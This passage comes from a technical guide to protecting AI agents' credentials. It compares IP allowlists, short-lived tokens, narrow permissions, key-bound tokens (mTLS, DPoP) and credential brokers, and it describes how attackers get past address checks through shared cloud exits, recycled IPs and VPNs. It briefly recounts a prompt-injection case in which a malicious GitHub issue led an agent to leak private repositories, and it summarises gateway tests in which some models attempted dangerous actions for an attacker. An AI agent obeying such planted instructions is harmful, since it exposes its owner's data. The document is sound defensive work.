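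In the best-known case Bellovin describes, the "AS 7007" incident, an internet provider accidentally announced that it had the best routes to most of the internet. Even after the provider turned off its router, the world's routing tables took more than four hours to settle. Bellovin also describes deliberate cases in which spammers took over a route, sent their email and then withdrew the route. These cases are closer to an attack on an allowlist, because the spammers sent traffic from addresses that belonged to someone else.

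In 2004 Bellovin considered defence against routing attacks a research problem. Many networks have since adopted route origin validation, in which the holder of an address block signs a statement naming the network that may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the statement. Protection was still incomplete in 2026, because not every holder had signed a statement and not every network rejected false routes. The check also covers only a route's claimed origin, so it can miss a false path that lists the correct origin network.

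Rerouting is a difficult and conspicuous way to use one stolen key. Networks generally ignore IPv4 routes for blocks smaller than a /24, so an attacker who wants one address has to divert at least 256. The operator's own replies may also go astray, and administrators around the world can see the false route. As far as the published accounts show, none of the key thefts described earlier involved rerouting. Rerouting is a more realistic concern for a key that controls a large amount of money than for a typical agent's key.

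### Everyone behind the same exit

An attacker doesn't have to forge an address if they can send requests from an approved one. They could do this from any computer on an office network, or from their own program on a shared service. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) notes that on platforms that host customers' applications, programs on the same machine often share its public address. The study used shared addresses on one such platform, Heroku, as a sign that two programs were running on the same machine. An operator who approves such an address also approves the other customers' programs that share it.

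The same problem affects agents that call tools from an AI company's servers. Suppose an operator's agent uses Claude, and Anthropic's servers call a tool on the operator's network with the agent's key. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two IPv4 ranges for these outgoing requests, 160.79.104.0/21 and 153.61.208.0/20, which contain 2,048 + 4,096 = 6,144 addresses. The operator configures the tool to accept the key only from these ranges.

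This list covers only about one in every 699,000 IPv4 addresses. The thief's laptop at 198.51.100.7 would fail the check. But Anthropic doesn't give customers their own addresses, so the ranges are not specific to the operator.

The allowlist therefore also admits requests that Anthropic's servers make for other customers. Those requests fail without the key, but if a thief has the key and can get one of Anthropic's services to send it to the tool, the request will come from an approved address. This increases *s*, the share of outside attackers who can obtain an approved address, in the formula from the fourth section. The size of the increase depends more on how easily a stranger can open an account and choose the credential that the service sends than on the number of addresses.

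Approving a single address (a /32) can be less safe than approving a /24 range that only the operator uses. If the single address belongs to a busy shared service, approving it may admit thousands of strangers.

### Addresses that change hands

Anthropic also lists five addresses it no longer uses and tells customers to remove them from their firewall rules. If a customer leaves them in place, the firewall will admit whoever uses those addresses next.

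When an operator deletes a rented cloud machine, its public IPv4 address usually returns to the provider's pool and later goes to another customer. Pauley and colleagues report that AWS chooses addresses roughly at random and waits at least 30 minutes before reusing one. If the old address is still on a key's allowlist, the next customer's machine will pass the address check.

Eric Pauley and his colleagues at Penn State measured a related problem in *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022). Starting in March 2021, they rented more than 3 million servers in one AWS region over 101 days. Each rental lasted 10 minutes, according to IT Brew's *Cloud squatters find data meant for previous tenants* (2022). The servers received 1.5 million different addresses, or 56% of the available pool. According to Penn State, the servers listened without requesting or sending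 any data.

The servers received more than 5 million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions and locations. The team also found 5,446 domain names that were exploitable because they still pointed to addresses their owners had given up, including 23 of the 1,000 most popular domains.

The study measured traffic sent *to* old addresses, while an outdated allowlist accepts traffic *from* them. It shows that organisations often forget to remove references to addresses they no longer control, but not how often they forget allowlist entries. Allowlist entries may be easier to overlook because an outdated one causes no error, whereas an application that contacts an old address will probably stop working.

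Pauley and colleagues (2025) say that nobody has yet observed an attacker using a recycled address to pass an allowlist. They consider the attack exceedingly difficult, because an attacker must receive the right address by chance and then work out which services accept it. The second step may be easier for someone with a stolen key, since they can often tell from the key which service issued it. The first step is still expensive. An attacker who rented 3 million servers would have had slightly better than even odds of receiving any particular address in the pool, according to the 2022 study's figures.

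The 2025 paper also measured how long outdated references last, using web requests that reached the team's cloud servers between March 2021 and March 2024. The durations roughly followed an exponential curve with a fitted value of about 180 days. If this is the curve's mean, the share of references that remain after *t* days is:

**Share remaining = e^(−*t*/180)**

About 85% would remain after 30 days and 13% after a year. These figures are for references that produced repeated web traffic, so allowlist entries could last longer or not as long.

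Cloud providers could reduce the risk by changing how they assign addresses. Pauley and colleagues propose tracking how long each customer usually keeps an address. A customer who repeatedly rents and releases addresses would mostly receive ones that others had also held briefly, or that had been unused for a long time. In simulations, an attacker with many accounts found outdated settings at a rate 83.8% lower than under random assignment. Major providers had not adopted the method when the paper appeared.

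Operators can guard against address reuse themselves. *Cloud Squatting*, the researchers' guide to the problem, recommends reserving addresses so that the organisation keeps them until it chooses to release them. An organisation can also bring its own addresses to the cloud or use IPv6, which has so many addresses that providers never need to reuse them. Before releasing an address, an operator should remove it from every allowlist. AWS's check for a single machine avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on public addresses.

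### Rules by provider or country

Some operators don't know an agent's exact address, so they approve a whole cloud region, which makes the rule much weaker. The sizes of the three regions below come from Pauley and colleagues.

| What the operator approves | IPv4 addresses | Who else can send from them |
|---|---|---|
| One reserved address | 1 | Anyone behind the operator's exit |
| Anthropic's outgoing ranges | 6,144 | Users of Anthropic services that send requests from them |
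| Google Cloud, us-central-1 | 2.8 million | Anyone who rents a machine there |
| Azure, eastus | 3.3 million | Anyone who rents a machine there |
| AWS, us-east-1 | 16 million | Anyone who rents a machine there |

An attacker can satisfy a rule that allows a whole cloud region by renting any machine there, whatever its address. The price may not deter them much, because criminals often use free trials or hijacked accounts. Such a rule still blocks thieves who connect through Tor or from home instead of renting a machine there, but it makes *s* much higher than a rule for one exact address does.

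Country rules are weaker still. A rule that allows traffic from a large country may admit hundreds of millions of addresses, including those of homes, offices, cloud providers and commercial VPNs. VPN companies commonly let customers choose the country where their traffic exits. The attackers in the Snowflake thefts already used commercial VPNs, so they might only have needed to choose a different exit to get past a country rule.

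Country rules also rely on estimates. An IP address doesn't contain a country, so the service looks up the country in a database compiled from registration records and network measurements. The database may be wrong, particularly after a block of addresses moves to a new owner. An error can block a legitimate agent or admit a request from another country.

A country rule can make sense for people who connect from many networks as they travel within one country. An agent in a controlled environment usually has a few known egress addresses, so its operator can approve only those.

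## How does it compare with other ways to protect an agent's key?

A source restriction limits where a stolen key works. Operators can also limit how long a stolen key works, limit what the key can do, require proof of a private key with every request, or keep the key away from the agent. Requiring proof of a private key is the closest alternative to a source restriction. It is more precise than checking the address, but both the agent's software and the service have to support it, whereas a source restriction works with an ordinary API key. Neither method stops an attacker who controls the agent, and narrow permissions do the most to limit what that attacker can do.

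### Short-lived credentials

A service refuses a short-lived credential after a set time, so the software around the agent gets a new one before then. A thief's copy expires too, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Many of the leaked keys that GitGuardian found still working after more than three years would have been useless within hours if they had been short-lived.

How much a short token lifetime helps depends on how quickly the thief acts. A token copied at a random point in its life works for another half of its lifetime on average, or 30 minutes for a one-hour token. In the May 2026 attack that Sysdig recorded, the attacker took less than six minutes to get from the first AWS request to the last database session. A 15-minute token copied at a random moment has a 60% chance of lasting at least six more minutes. A five-minute token would always have expired by then, but the attacker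 had already used the AWS access to get an SSH key, which would still have worked.

The agent also has to prove that it is entitled to each new token. Often it does this with a longer-lived credential, and a thief who copies that credential can keep getting new tokens. An operator can keep the longer-lived credential on a different machine, as with the orchestrator in Ory's example, or restrict it by source address.

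### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit what a key can do wherever it is used, including by the agent itself. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach. The agent could not have read the private repositories if its token had covered only the public one.

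A service's own permissions are often too coarse. For example, a key may allow payments without limiting who receives them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and approves or refuses each action an agent attempts. It checks whether the user's role allows the tool, whether the details (such as a file path or a payment's recipient) are acceptable, and whether the agent has exceeded a rate limit. The agent has no credentials that would let it change these rules.

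Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, running each up to five times. The models that completed all eight never attempted the dangerous action in 38% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model. With the gateway in place, no dangerous action went through. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test treated the person giving instructions as someone other than the agent's owner, and the rules denied non-owners the tools the attacks needed. It does show that the outcome no longer depended on the model.

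A banking test shows the drawback more clearly. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven actions that two models attempted for the attacker, including payments and password changes. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. That one blocked payment lowered the share of ordinary tasks the models completed from 100% to 80%, so the 80% figure is imprecise, but rules strict enough to stop an attacker will sometimes block the owner's legitimate actions too.

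Each user also signs their messages with a secret key, and the gateway gives the agent the permissions of the last user whose signature was valid. In tests of nine attacks based on real agent failures, the full design blocked all nine, while rules that ignored the user's identity blocked four. Kodathala wrote those simpler rules for the comparison instead of testing a competing product. Signatures don't help when the agent reads a poisoned document while working for its owner, because the agent then has the owner's permissions.

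### Binding a token to a certificate

A key-bound token works only if the sender proves that it holds a particular private key. The sender does this by signing a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The private key never has to leave the sender, whereas a bearer credential goes to the service with every request.

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, set out a standard that builds this proof into the encrypted connection. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate containing its public key and proves that it holds the private key. Binding works as follows:

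1. The agent's software opens a mutual TLS connection to the authorization server, which issues tokens.
2. The authorization server issues a token and records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the agent's certificate with it.
3. The agent's software connects to the service with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The service computes the hash of the certificate used for the connection and compares it with the one recorded for the token. If they differ, it refuses the request.

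A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it with their own certificate, because that certificate has the wrong hash. A copy of the agent's certificate would match, but the thief can't complete the connection without the agent's private key.

The service doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, so the agent's software can make its own. Replacing the certificate invalidates every token bound to it, so the agent has to request new ones.

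Mutual TLS is harder to use when a proxy sits in front of the service. The agent's connection ends at the proxy, which has to pass the certificate details to the service securely, and the standard doesn't specify how. Source address checks have the same problem.

### DPoP

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts the proof in the request instead of the connection. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, designed it for cases where mutual TLS is unavailable or inconvenient, such as applications that run in a web browser. It has four steps:

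1. The agent's software creates a key pair and asks the authorization server for a token. It attaches a proof, which is a short signed message containing the public key, the request's method and web address, the time and a unique identifier.
2. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token tied to a hash of the public key.
3. For each request to the service, the agent's software signs a new proof that also contains a hash of the token.
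4. The service checks the signature and the other contents of the proof, and confirms that the proof's public key is the one tied to the token. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

Suppose the agent asks the code host for a list of repositories, and both the token and the proof end up in a log. A thief can't use that proof to delete a repository, because deletion uses a different method, and can't sign a new proof without the private key. The thief could repeat the original request, but only while the proof is recent, which should mean seconds or minutes. A service that remembers the identifiers of proofs it has already seen can refuse the repeated request too.

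A service that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must refuse a DPoP token that arrives without a proof, but a service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Ory's signed address lists have a similar weakness.

### When the attacker reaches the private key

If the agent's software keeps the private key in an ordinary file, malware that copies the token can copy the key too, and an attacker can then use both from anywhere. Malware already looks for such files. Ganesan cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Binding still protects a token that leaks without the key, as it might through a log or a chat transcript.

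A security chip can hold the private key and sign with it without releasing it. Malware that controls the agent then can't copy the key, but it can request signatures for as long as it keeps control. According to Fett and colleagues, an attacker can use the resulting proofs on the victim's device or on their own. Adding a source restriction to the same token would block requests from the attacker's device, although the attacker might still be able to send them from the agent's machine.

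An attacker who briefly controls the machine could also sign proofs dated in the future and use them later from elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this on a work computer. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. Otherwise, the prepared proofs work until the token they name expires, so the standard advises services without this requirement to avoid long-lived tokens. The attacker may also be able to get a new token, bound to their own key, that would keep working after the operator cleans the machine.

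Ganesan proposes a system for agents that combines hardware-held keys with narrow permissions. A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, uses a different key for each service. The software that runs the agent tells the authenticator which service it is connected to, so a misled model can't get a signature meant for another site. A person signs a statement listing which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when that authority expires. The person must also approve riskier actions, which they can do from their phone. The service then issues a short-lived DPoP token.

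Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five documented incidents and contained the other two. It would have stopped the Shai-Hulud worm from publishing infected packages because a person would have had to approve each publication. An address restriction probably wouldn't have stopped it. But nobody has yet built the full system, so these judgements are untested. Ganesan notes that people may approve requests without reading them, and that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The design doesn't protect against malware with administrator rights on a developer's machine.

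### Credential brokers

A credential broker holds the key and adds it to approved requests, so the agent never sees the key and can't leave it in a shell file. Maiti describes one that runs in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends its request without a key to a local address, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request to the model provider and returns the answer. It also limits how often the agent can send requests, how large they can be and where they can go. Maiti lists the broker as part of a system the company was still moving to, so results from its existing agents don't show how well the broker works.

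Kenney and colleagues tested their company's broker from inside the environment where agents run code. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code had no GitHub key. They then looked for the key in environment variables, common file locations and the request as the code saw it. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat what they receive, in case the broker had attached the key to a request for the wrong destination. All 16 checks had the expected result.

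In a separate test, a connection failed because the broker put the key in a header when the service expected it in the web address. No key leaked, but the failure shows that a broker has to know how each service accepts credentials. The company that sells the broker ran these tests. There were few of them, and they didn't cover redirects or an approved destination that an attacker had taken over.

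Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the broker by rating each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. The score for reuse of a long-lived token fell from 20 to 8, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The smaller drop makes sense because hiding a key doesn't reduce what it can do. The scores rank the threats by expert judgement and aren't probabilities, so a fall from 20 to 8 doesn't mean that the risk fell by 60%.

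Kodathala's gateway includes a broker on the gateway's machine. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway fills in the real value after approving the action. In Kodathala's tests with two agent systems, if the built-in shell, file and web tools were left on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. The broker leaves those tools without a long-lived key to use, but the study doesn't measure the broker's effect separately.

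A key held by a broker can still be stolen. It is usually still a bearer credential, so it would work anywhere if it leaked, and a break-in at the broker could expose the keys of every agent it serves. The agent must also identify itself to the broker. If it uses an ordinary token, a thief who copies that token may be able to send requests through the broker.

### Four attacks compared

The table assumes that the allowlist is an ordinary one containing the operator's egress address, that the private key is held in hardware, and that the broker runs on a separate machine. "Works" means the attacker's requests succeed.

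| Attack | Source restriction | Short-lived credential | Narrow permissions | Key-bound token | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copied key used outside | Blocked | Works until expiry | Works for permitted actions | Blocked | Agent has no key to copy |
| A copied key used from another machine behind the same address | Works | Works until expiry | Works for permitted actions | Blocked | Agent has no key to copy |
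| Control of the agent's process | Works | Works, with renewals | Works for permitted actions | Works while control lasts | Works through the broker |
| Full control of its machine | Works | Works, with renewals | Works for the permitted actions of every key on the machine | Works while control lasts | Works through the broker |

An ordinary allowlist can't stop another machine behind the same address, but AWS's policy for a single machine would.

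An attacker who controls the agent's process can use each new short-lived credential as it arrives. Once the operator removes the attacker, the last stolen credential soon expires, and the attacker loses access unless they also took the credential the agent uses for renewals.

The entries for key-bound tokens depend on the hardware. If the private key is in a file that the agent can read, an attacker who controls the agent's process can copy it. If another program on the machine holds the key without a security chip, the attacker usually needs full control of the machine to copy it. Either way, someone who copies both the key and the token can use them from anywhere.

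The broker's location matters for the same reason. If Maiti's broker is properly isolated, an attacker who controls only the agent's process can send requests through it but can't read its keys. An attacker who controls the whole machine could read them, because the broker runs there too. If the broker were on a separate machine, even that attacker would have to send requests through it and follow its rules.

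Narrow permissions offer less protection when an attacker fully controls a machine that several agents share. Each agent's key may permit very little, but the attacker can use all the keys.

### Source restriction or key-bound tokens?

The case for source restriction is mainly practical. The service does the checking, so the agent's software doesn't have to change, and the check works with API keys that are years old. Many agent tools still use such keys. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, the system both binding standards were written for. Servers with fixed keys would have to change how they authenticate before they could use either standard.

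A customer can also restrict a key that another company holds. Okta protected its data by restricting Drift's token to Drift's addresses, without waiting for Drift to change its software. Binding the token to a private key would have required work by both Drift and Salesforce, and it might not have stopped the thieves. They took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment and could also have taken any private keys stored there in files. A source restriction doesn't depend on a second secret that a thief could steal.

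Key-bound tokens are better for agents whose addresses change. A coding agent on a laptop can move from an office to a home network and keep the same token. With an allowlist, the operator would have to include both networks or route the agent's traffic through a VPN. Key-bound tokens can distinguish machines behind one address, as long as each has its own private key. They also avoid the problems of shared cloud exits and recycled addresses.

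Binding a token to a key is the stronger protection against a copied credential if the agent and the service both support it and the machine has a security chip. Without a chip, the choice is less clear, because malware may copy both the token and the private key. For an old API key, an operator can usually use only a source restriction, a broker, or both.

Official advice on protecting tokens is still developing. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a first draft of recommendations for US government agencies and cloud providers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where both authors work, accepted comments on the draft until 30 January 2026. The consulting firm KPMG says in an alert that guidance specifically for AI agents will follow.

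### Combining the controls

A broker and a source restriction work particularly well together. Suppose the operator moves the code host's key from the agent's machine to a broker at 203.0.113.20 and configures the code host to accept the key only from that address. A thief who breaks into the agent's machine won't find the key there, and if the key leaks from the broker's records, it won't work from the thief's laptop. The agents must not share the broker's address, or a leaked key would also work from their machines.

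The broker must also check who is calling, since the code host will accept any request the broker forwards. The operator can restrict the token that the agent uses to call the broker to the agent's address, or bind it to a private key on the agent's machine. The operator usually has more control over the broker than over an outside code host, so binding may be possible with the broker even if the code host accepts only plain API keys.

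Short lifetimes reduce the main weakness of an allowlist, which is that it can't stop a thief who shares the agent's address. If such a thief copies a 15-minute token, the token stops working within 15 minutes. The allowlist in turn blocks thieves outside the network, who might otherwise do all their damage before the token expires.

None of these combinations does much about an attacker who keeps control of the agent. For that the operator needs narrower permissions, and the formula from the fourth section shows how much they can add. Let *h* be the share of the harm that remains after the operator narrows the key's permissions. If this reduces the harm from inside and outside misuse equally, the share of the original harm that remains is:

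**Remaining harm = *h*(*qs* + 1 − *q*)**

In the earlier example, with *q* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.05, a source restriction left 24% of the harm. Adding a key-bound token that stopped all the remaining outside use would reduce this to 20%. Narrowing the permissions enough to halve the harm from each misuse would instead reduce it to 12%. These numbers are illustrative, but when most of the remaining misuse comes from inside, an operator with a good source restriction will often gain more by removing permissions than by adding another check on copied keys.

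## What does it take to restrict the keys of many agents?

An operator needs an outgoing address that only the agents use, a separate credential for each agent at each service, and services that can check which address a request comes from. The last requirement is often the obstacle, because many services have no allowlist and others offer one only on enterprise plans or only for a whole account. The operator also has to keep the allowlists correct as networks change.

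### Ten agents and three services

Suppose an operator runs ten coding agents on AWS, each in a sandbox on its own virtual machine. Every agent calls OpenAI's model API, changes code on GitHub and saves files in S3. The operator creates 30 credentials, one for each agent at each service. If the agents shared keys, replacing a leaked key would interrupt all ten, and the services' logs might not show which agent had leaked it.

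The operator then reserves a public address, 203.0.113.12, and sends the agents' traffic to OpenAI and GitHub through a gateway that uses it. Office computers and build servers use other addresses.

At OpenAI, the operator creates a project for the agents and gives it an allowlist containing only 203.0.113.12. Each agent gets its own service account, an account for a program instead of a person. OpenAI also recommends giving keys an expiry date, and administrators can set a maximum lifetime for new ones. Some workloads can avoid long-lived keys by exchanging an identity from a trusted provider for a short-lived OpenAI token.

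GitHub's *Managing allowed IP addresses for your organization* describes a list of allowed IP addresses that covers everyone who uses the organisation's private code. The operator has to include the addresses of staff, build servers and outside tools as well as the agents' address, so a token copied from an agent works from all of those places. The operator could move the agents' repositories to a separate organisation with a shorter list, but if a company-wide enterprise account owns both organisations, the new one also inherits that account's approved addresses.

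For S3, the operator can use AWS's policy for a single machine, which requires a VPC endpoint. Requests through the endpoint don't come from 203.0.113.12, so a rule requiring that address would block them. Similarly, OpenAI offers a private connection from Azure networks but warns that this connection is not compatible with its allowlist.

| Service | What the restriction applies to | Where a key copied from one agent still works |
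|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' project | All ten agents' machines |
| GitHub | The whole organisation | All ten agents' machines and every other approved network |
| S3 | Each agent's role | That agent's machine |

### One address or ten?

If agents share one address, an OpenAI key stolen from one agent works from another agent's machine. Separate addresses prevent this only if the service can link each key to its own address. Some services can, including SafeBase, a product of the compliance company Drata. Drata announced in *API Key Scopes and IP Allow List* (2026) that each SafeBase key can have its own address list. Keys created before this change have no list until the customer adds one.

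At OpenAI, the operator would need ten projects, each with one agent and one address. On GitHub, ten addresses would give no extra protection, because the organisation's list would accept every agent's token from all ten. Separate addresses would only make it easier to tell from a log which machine sent a request.

Separate addresses can also be expensive. Tenki's *Networking & Egress* lists dedicated addresses for its rented build machines at $100 a month each, so ten would cost $1,000 a month.

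A cheaper compromise is to group the agents by risk. The operator could put the agents that read public web pages behind one address and those that publish software behind another, with a separate OpenAI project for each group. An attacker who took over a web-reading agent then couldn't use a publishing agent's OpenAI key from that machine. With two groups of five, a stolen OpenAI key would work from five of the agents' machines instead of ten.

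### What the AI companies offer

Anthropic and OpenAI have separate lists of allowed addresses for their workplace products and their developer APIs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced a beta version of its developer list on 5 November 2026. Customers enter up to 1,000 addresses or ranges in the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their API keys. The restriction applies only to requests to "covered services", so an operator should check that these include everything the agents use.

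Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan have to send their ranges to Anthropic, whose staff add them to that product's list. Anthropic's help page gives the private block 10.0.0.0/8 as an example, but customers need to send their public egress addresses.

OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes two IP allowlists for customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans. One covers people's use of the ChatGPT workspace and is off by default. The other covers the Compliance API, which gives a company's auditing software access to workspace records, and OpenAI always enforces it for Compliance API keys. Restricting a developer key that an agent uses to call OpenAI's models requires the separate developer list, which is available to all API customers.

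| Product | Who can use the list | What one list covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | Enterprise customers | The organisation |
| Claude developer API | Claude Console organisations, in beta | The organisation's requests to covered services |
| ChatGPT | Enterprise and Edu customers | The workspace |
| ChatGPT Compliance API | Enterprise and Edu customers | Compliance API traffic |
| OpenAI developer API | All API customers | An organisation or one project |
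| GitHub | Enterprise Cloud customers | An enterprise or one organisation |
| HCP Terraform | HCP Terraform customers | An organisation's users, all agent pools or chosen pools |

None of these products gives each key its own list. An account-wide list stops a stranger from using the keys it covers outside the approved networks, but it doesn't tie each agent's key to that agent's location.

A key's own list may still depend on an account-wide setting. At Turnkey, a key's list has no effect unless the organisation's list is also on. Turnkey also doesn't check requests made through sub-organisations against any list.

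### GitHub and HCP Terraform

GitHub's list applies to people and programs in every role, including the organisation's owners. It covers personal access tokens, SSH keys and most app tokens. *IP allow list coverage for EMU namespaces in general availability* (2026) reports that GitHub extended the list in June to repositories held under managed user accounts, which a company owns on behalf of its staff. The list can therefore also protect copies of private code that agents work on in those accounts.

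One exception affects agents that connect as a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on the platform. If somebody installs the app on a user account instead of the organisation, GitHub does not check the address when the app uses its installation token to reach the organisation. Operators should therefore install an agent's app on the organisation.

Other code hosts also charge for IP allowlisting. Aikido's *IP Allowlisting for Your Git Provider* lists it under GitLab's Premium and Ultimate plans and Bitbucket's Premium plan, and says Azure DevOps uses Microsoft's Conditional Access.

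HCP Terraform is HashiCorp's online service for setting up cloud infrastructure from configuration files. Its "agents" are ordinary programs that do this work inside a customer's network, and customers group them into pools. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform adds IP allow lists* explains that an organisation's IP allow list covers people and programs that use the website or API, but agents are restricted only if their pool has been assigned a list.

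An administrator can create this gap by accident. HashiCorp's *Create and manage IP allowlists* warns that changing a list's scope to "Entire organization" removes its pool assignments. If a pool had no other list, its agents' tokens would work from anywhere, even though the organisation still appeared to have an allowlist.

HashiCorp also exempts organisation owners and connected code hosts from the check. An owner's credential is the one an operator would most want to restrict, so an AI agent that manages infrastructure through HCP Terraform should not be given one.

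### When the agents' addresses change

Agents on hosted platforms often can't use a fixed address. In *401 ip_not_authorized on Render*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Nik_24 described a key that worked on their own computer but failed on the hosting platform Render. The error message gave the address as the reason, although Nik_24 could find no allowlist in the settings. A reply directed them to OpenAI's allowlist page. The cause is uncertain, but an allowlist with only the developer's own address would produce the same result.

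GitHub's allowlist also blocks some of GitHub's own hosted machines. An organisation that turns it on can't use Codespaces, GitHub's online development environments, for its repositories. It has to run automated GitHub Actions jobs on its own machines or on larger GitHub machines with fixed addresses. An agent that runs in a Codespace or on a standard Actions machine therefore has to move.

A platform's published addresses may cover only some of an agent's traffic. Qoder, which hosts cloud agents, publishes fixed addresses for calls to outside tools through MCP, but its sandboxes reach the public internet from other addresses. If an operator approves only the published addresses, a tool call can succeed while a command the same agent runs in its sandbox fails. Operators should also find out whether other customers share the published addresses.

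If the agents' usual region fails and a standby gateway in a second region sends their traffic from 192.0.2.12, OpenAI and GitHub will refuse it unless that address is already on their lists. Adding the address after the failure could leave the agents without OpenAI for up to 15 minutes while the change takes effect. OpenAI tells customers to check their disaster-recovery addresses before turning on an organisation's list. The agents' S3 policy doesn't name a public address, but the second region needs its own endpoint.

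A switch from IPv4 to IPv6 can block an agent even if it hasn't moved. A machine with both kinds of address may connect over either, and Cloudflare's *Dedicated egress IPs* says that its gateway can't control which one a connection uses. GitHub is gradually adding IPv6 and warns customers to put any IPv6 addresses they need on their allowlists. Otherwise, an agent that has always connected over IPv4 could lose access when GitHub starts receiving its requests over IPv6. The operator can list both addresses or turn off IPv6 for the agents' outgoing traffic.

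### Suppliers that connect from their own networks

An outside tool that uses a restricted key needs its address on the list. GitHub can import the addresses an app's maker publishes and update them when they change. These entries apply only to requests from that app, so they don't let a token copied from an agent work from the maker's network.

Atlassian's *Set up a GitHub IP allow list* supports this automatic method for its own app but reports that GitHub has refused some of the app's requests even when the right ranges were on the list. Atlassian's workaround is to enter each address separately, which gives the customer more entries to maintain.

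Some suppliers don't publish the addresses a customer needs. HashiCorp's *IP ranges* lists fixed addresses for notifications and connections to code hosts, but not for Terraform jobs that run on HashiCorp's machines. Customers who need a predictable address for those jobs have to run them on their own Terraform agents.

Publishing the missing ranges would not help much. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Is there a list of source ip addresses/networks for Terraform Cloud runs?*, anyone can run a configuration on the hosted machines and make it send requests to any destination, so approving those machines would be little better than allowing connections from the whole internet.

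### People who work from anywhere

An account-wide list of allowed IP addresses can require an operator to change how employees connect, even if the aim is only to protect agents. A programmer who works from home and hotels, for example, needs a fixed outgoing IP address, usually through a VPN.

Okta blocked the use of its stolen Drift token by restricting where connections could come from. It says this work included setting up restrictions in Salesforce for both people and programs, and moving all employees to a cloud-based VPN with private exit addresses. "Private" presumably means that only Okta uses them, because Salesforce couldn't see an address internal to Okta's network. Okta doesn't say how much money or staff time the work took.

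The company wants address restrictions on all of its online applications, but many suppliers don't offer them, so paying for a VPN protects only the services that can check addresses. An operator can spend less where a service restricts agents separately, as OpenAI does with projects. GitHub's list applies to the whole organisation, so the operator has less choice there.

Commercial services can provide reserved exits for staff. Cloudflare supplies at least two, in different cities in case one location fails. Each has an IPv4 address and an IPv6 range that the customer doesn't share with others who route traffic through Cloudflare's network. The customer still has to make sure every employee's device sends its traffic through the service.

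### Record first, then enforce

Turning on an incomplete list can stop legitimate work immediately. Klarna's *Set up IP address restrictions* describes a safer process for companies that use the payment firm's API. A customer must first turn on a reporting mode, in which Klarna checks each request's address but doesn't block anything. The response includes a header with one of three results:

- `ALLOWED` means the address is on the list.
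- `DENIED` means it isn't, so enforcement would block the request.
- `INVALID` means a technical fault prevented the check.

The customer sends requests from every expected location, corrects the list and repeats the test until every result is `ALLOWED`. The customer can then start enforcement immediately or schedule it up to three months ahead. The header disappears once enforcement begins.

In reporting mode, the warning header goes to whoever sent the request, so when a thief uses a copied key, the thief rather than the owner receives the warning. The mode helps customers find gaps in their own lists, but they shouldn't rely on it to detect theft. An operator who collects addresses from a service's logs should also find out who uses each one before approving it, since one could belong to a thief.

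The recording period has to include rare jobs. If a job runs once every 30 days, a seven-day recording that starts at a random time has only a 23% chance (7/30) of including it. The operator can run such jobs during the recording and switch the agents to the standby region for a short test.

Many services have no reporting mode. OpenAI suggests starting with one non-critical project, and both OpenAI and GitHub let an operator check whether a particular address matches the list. That check helps only with addresses the operator already knows about.

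### Changing a list safely

When the agents move to a new gateway, the operator can avoid an interruption by changing the lists in this order:

1. Add the new address to every list that contains the old one.
2. Wait for the slowest service to apply the change, then send a test request from the new address.
3. Move the agents.
4. Remove the old address from every list, confirm that each service has applied the change, and only then give the address up.

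The final step prevents the next holder of a recycled address from passing the check. A record of which lists contain each address makes this step easier to complete. The record should include suppliers' addresses too, since a supplier can retire one without the operator changing anything.

Step 4 is awkward at Klarna because customers can add an address during enforcement but must return to reporting mode to remove one. Keys then work from anywhere until enforcement resumes, so an operator removing an address because of a break-in should revoke the exposed keys first. Revoking first is also sensible at other services, because a removed address may keep working for several minutes.

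An operator also needs a way to regain access if a mistake in the list locks them out. GitHub recommends having more than one owner and including a fixed backup network on the list. In ChatGPT, an administrator can turn off the list in the workspace settings, but if nobody can reach the workspace, the customer has to contact OpenAI support.

OpenAI's developer list doesn't limit where owners can sign in to manage it, so they can correct a mistake from anywhere. But someone who takes over an owner's account could also remove the restriction from anywhere. The accounts that control allowlists therefore need strong sign-in protection, and agents shouldn't have access to them.

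### Testing that the key fails

A successful request from an agent's machine shows that the list isn't blocking the agent, but the request would also succeed if the operator had forgotten to turn the list on. To test the restriction, the operator has to try a valid key from an unapproved machine.

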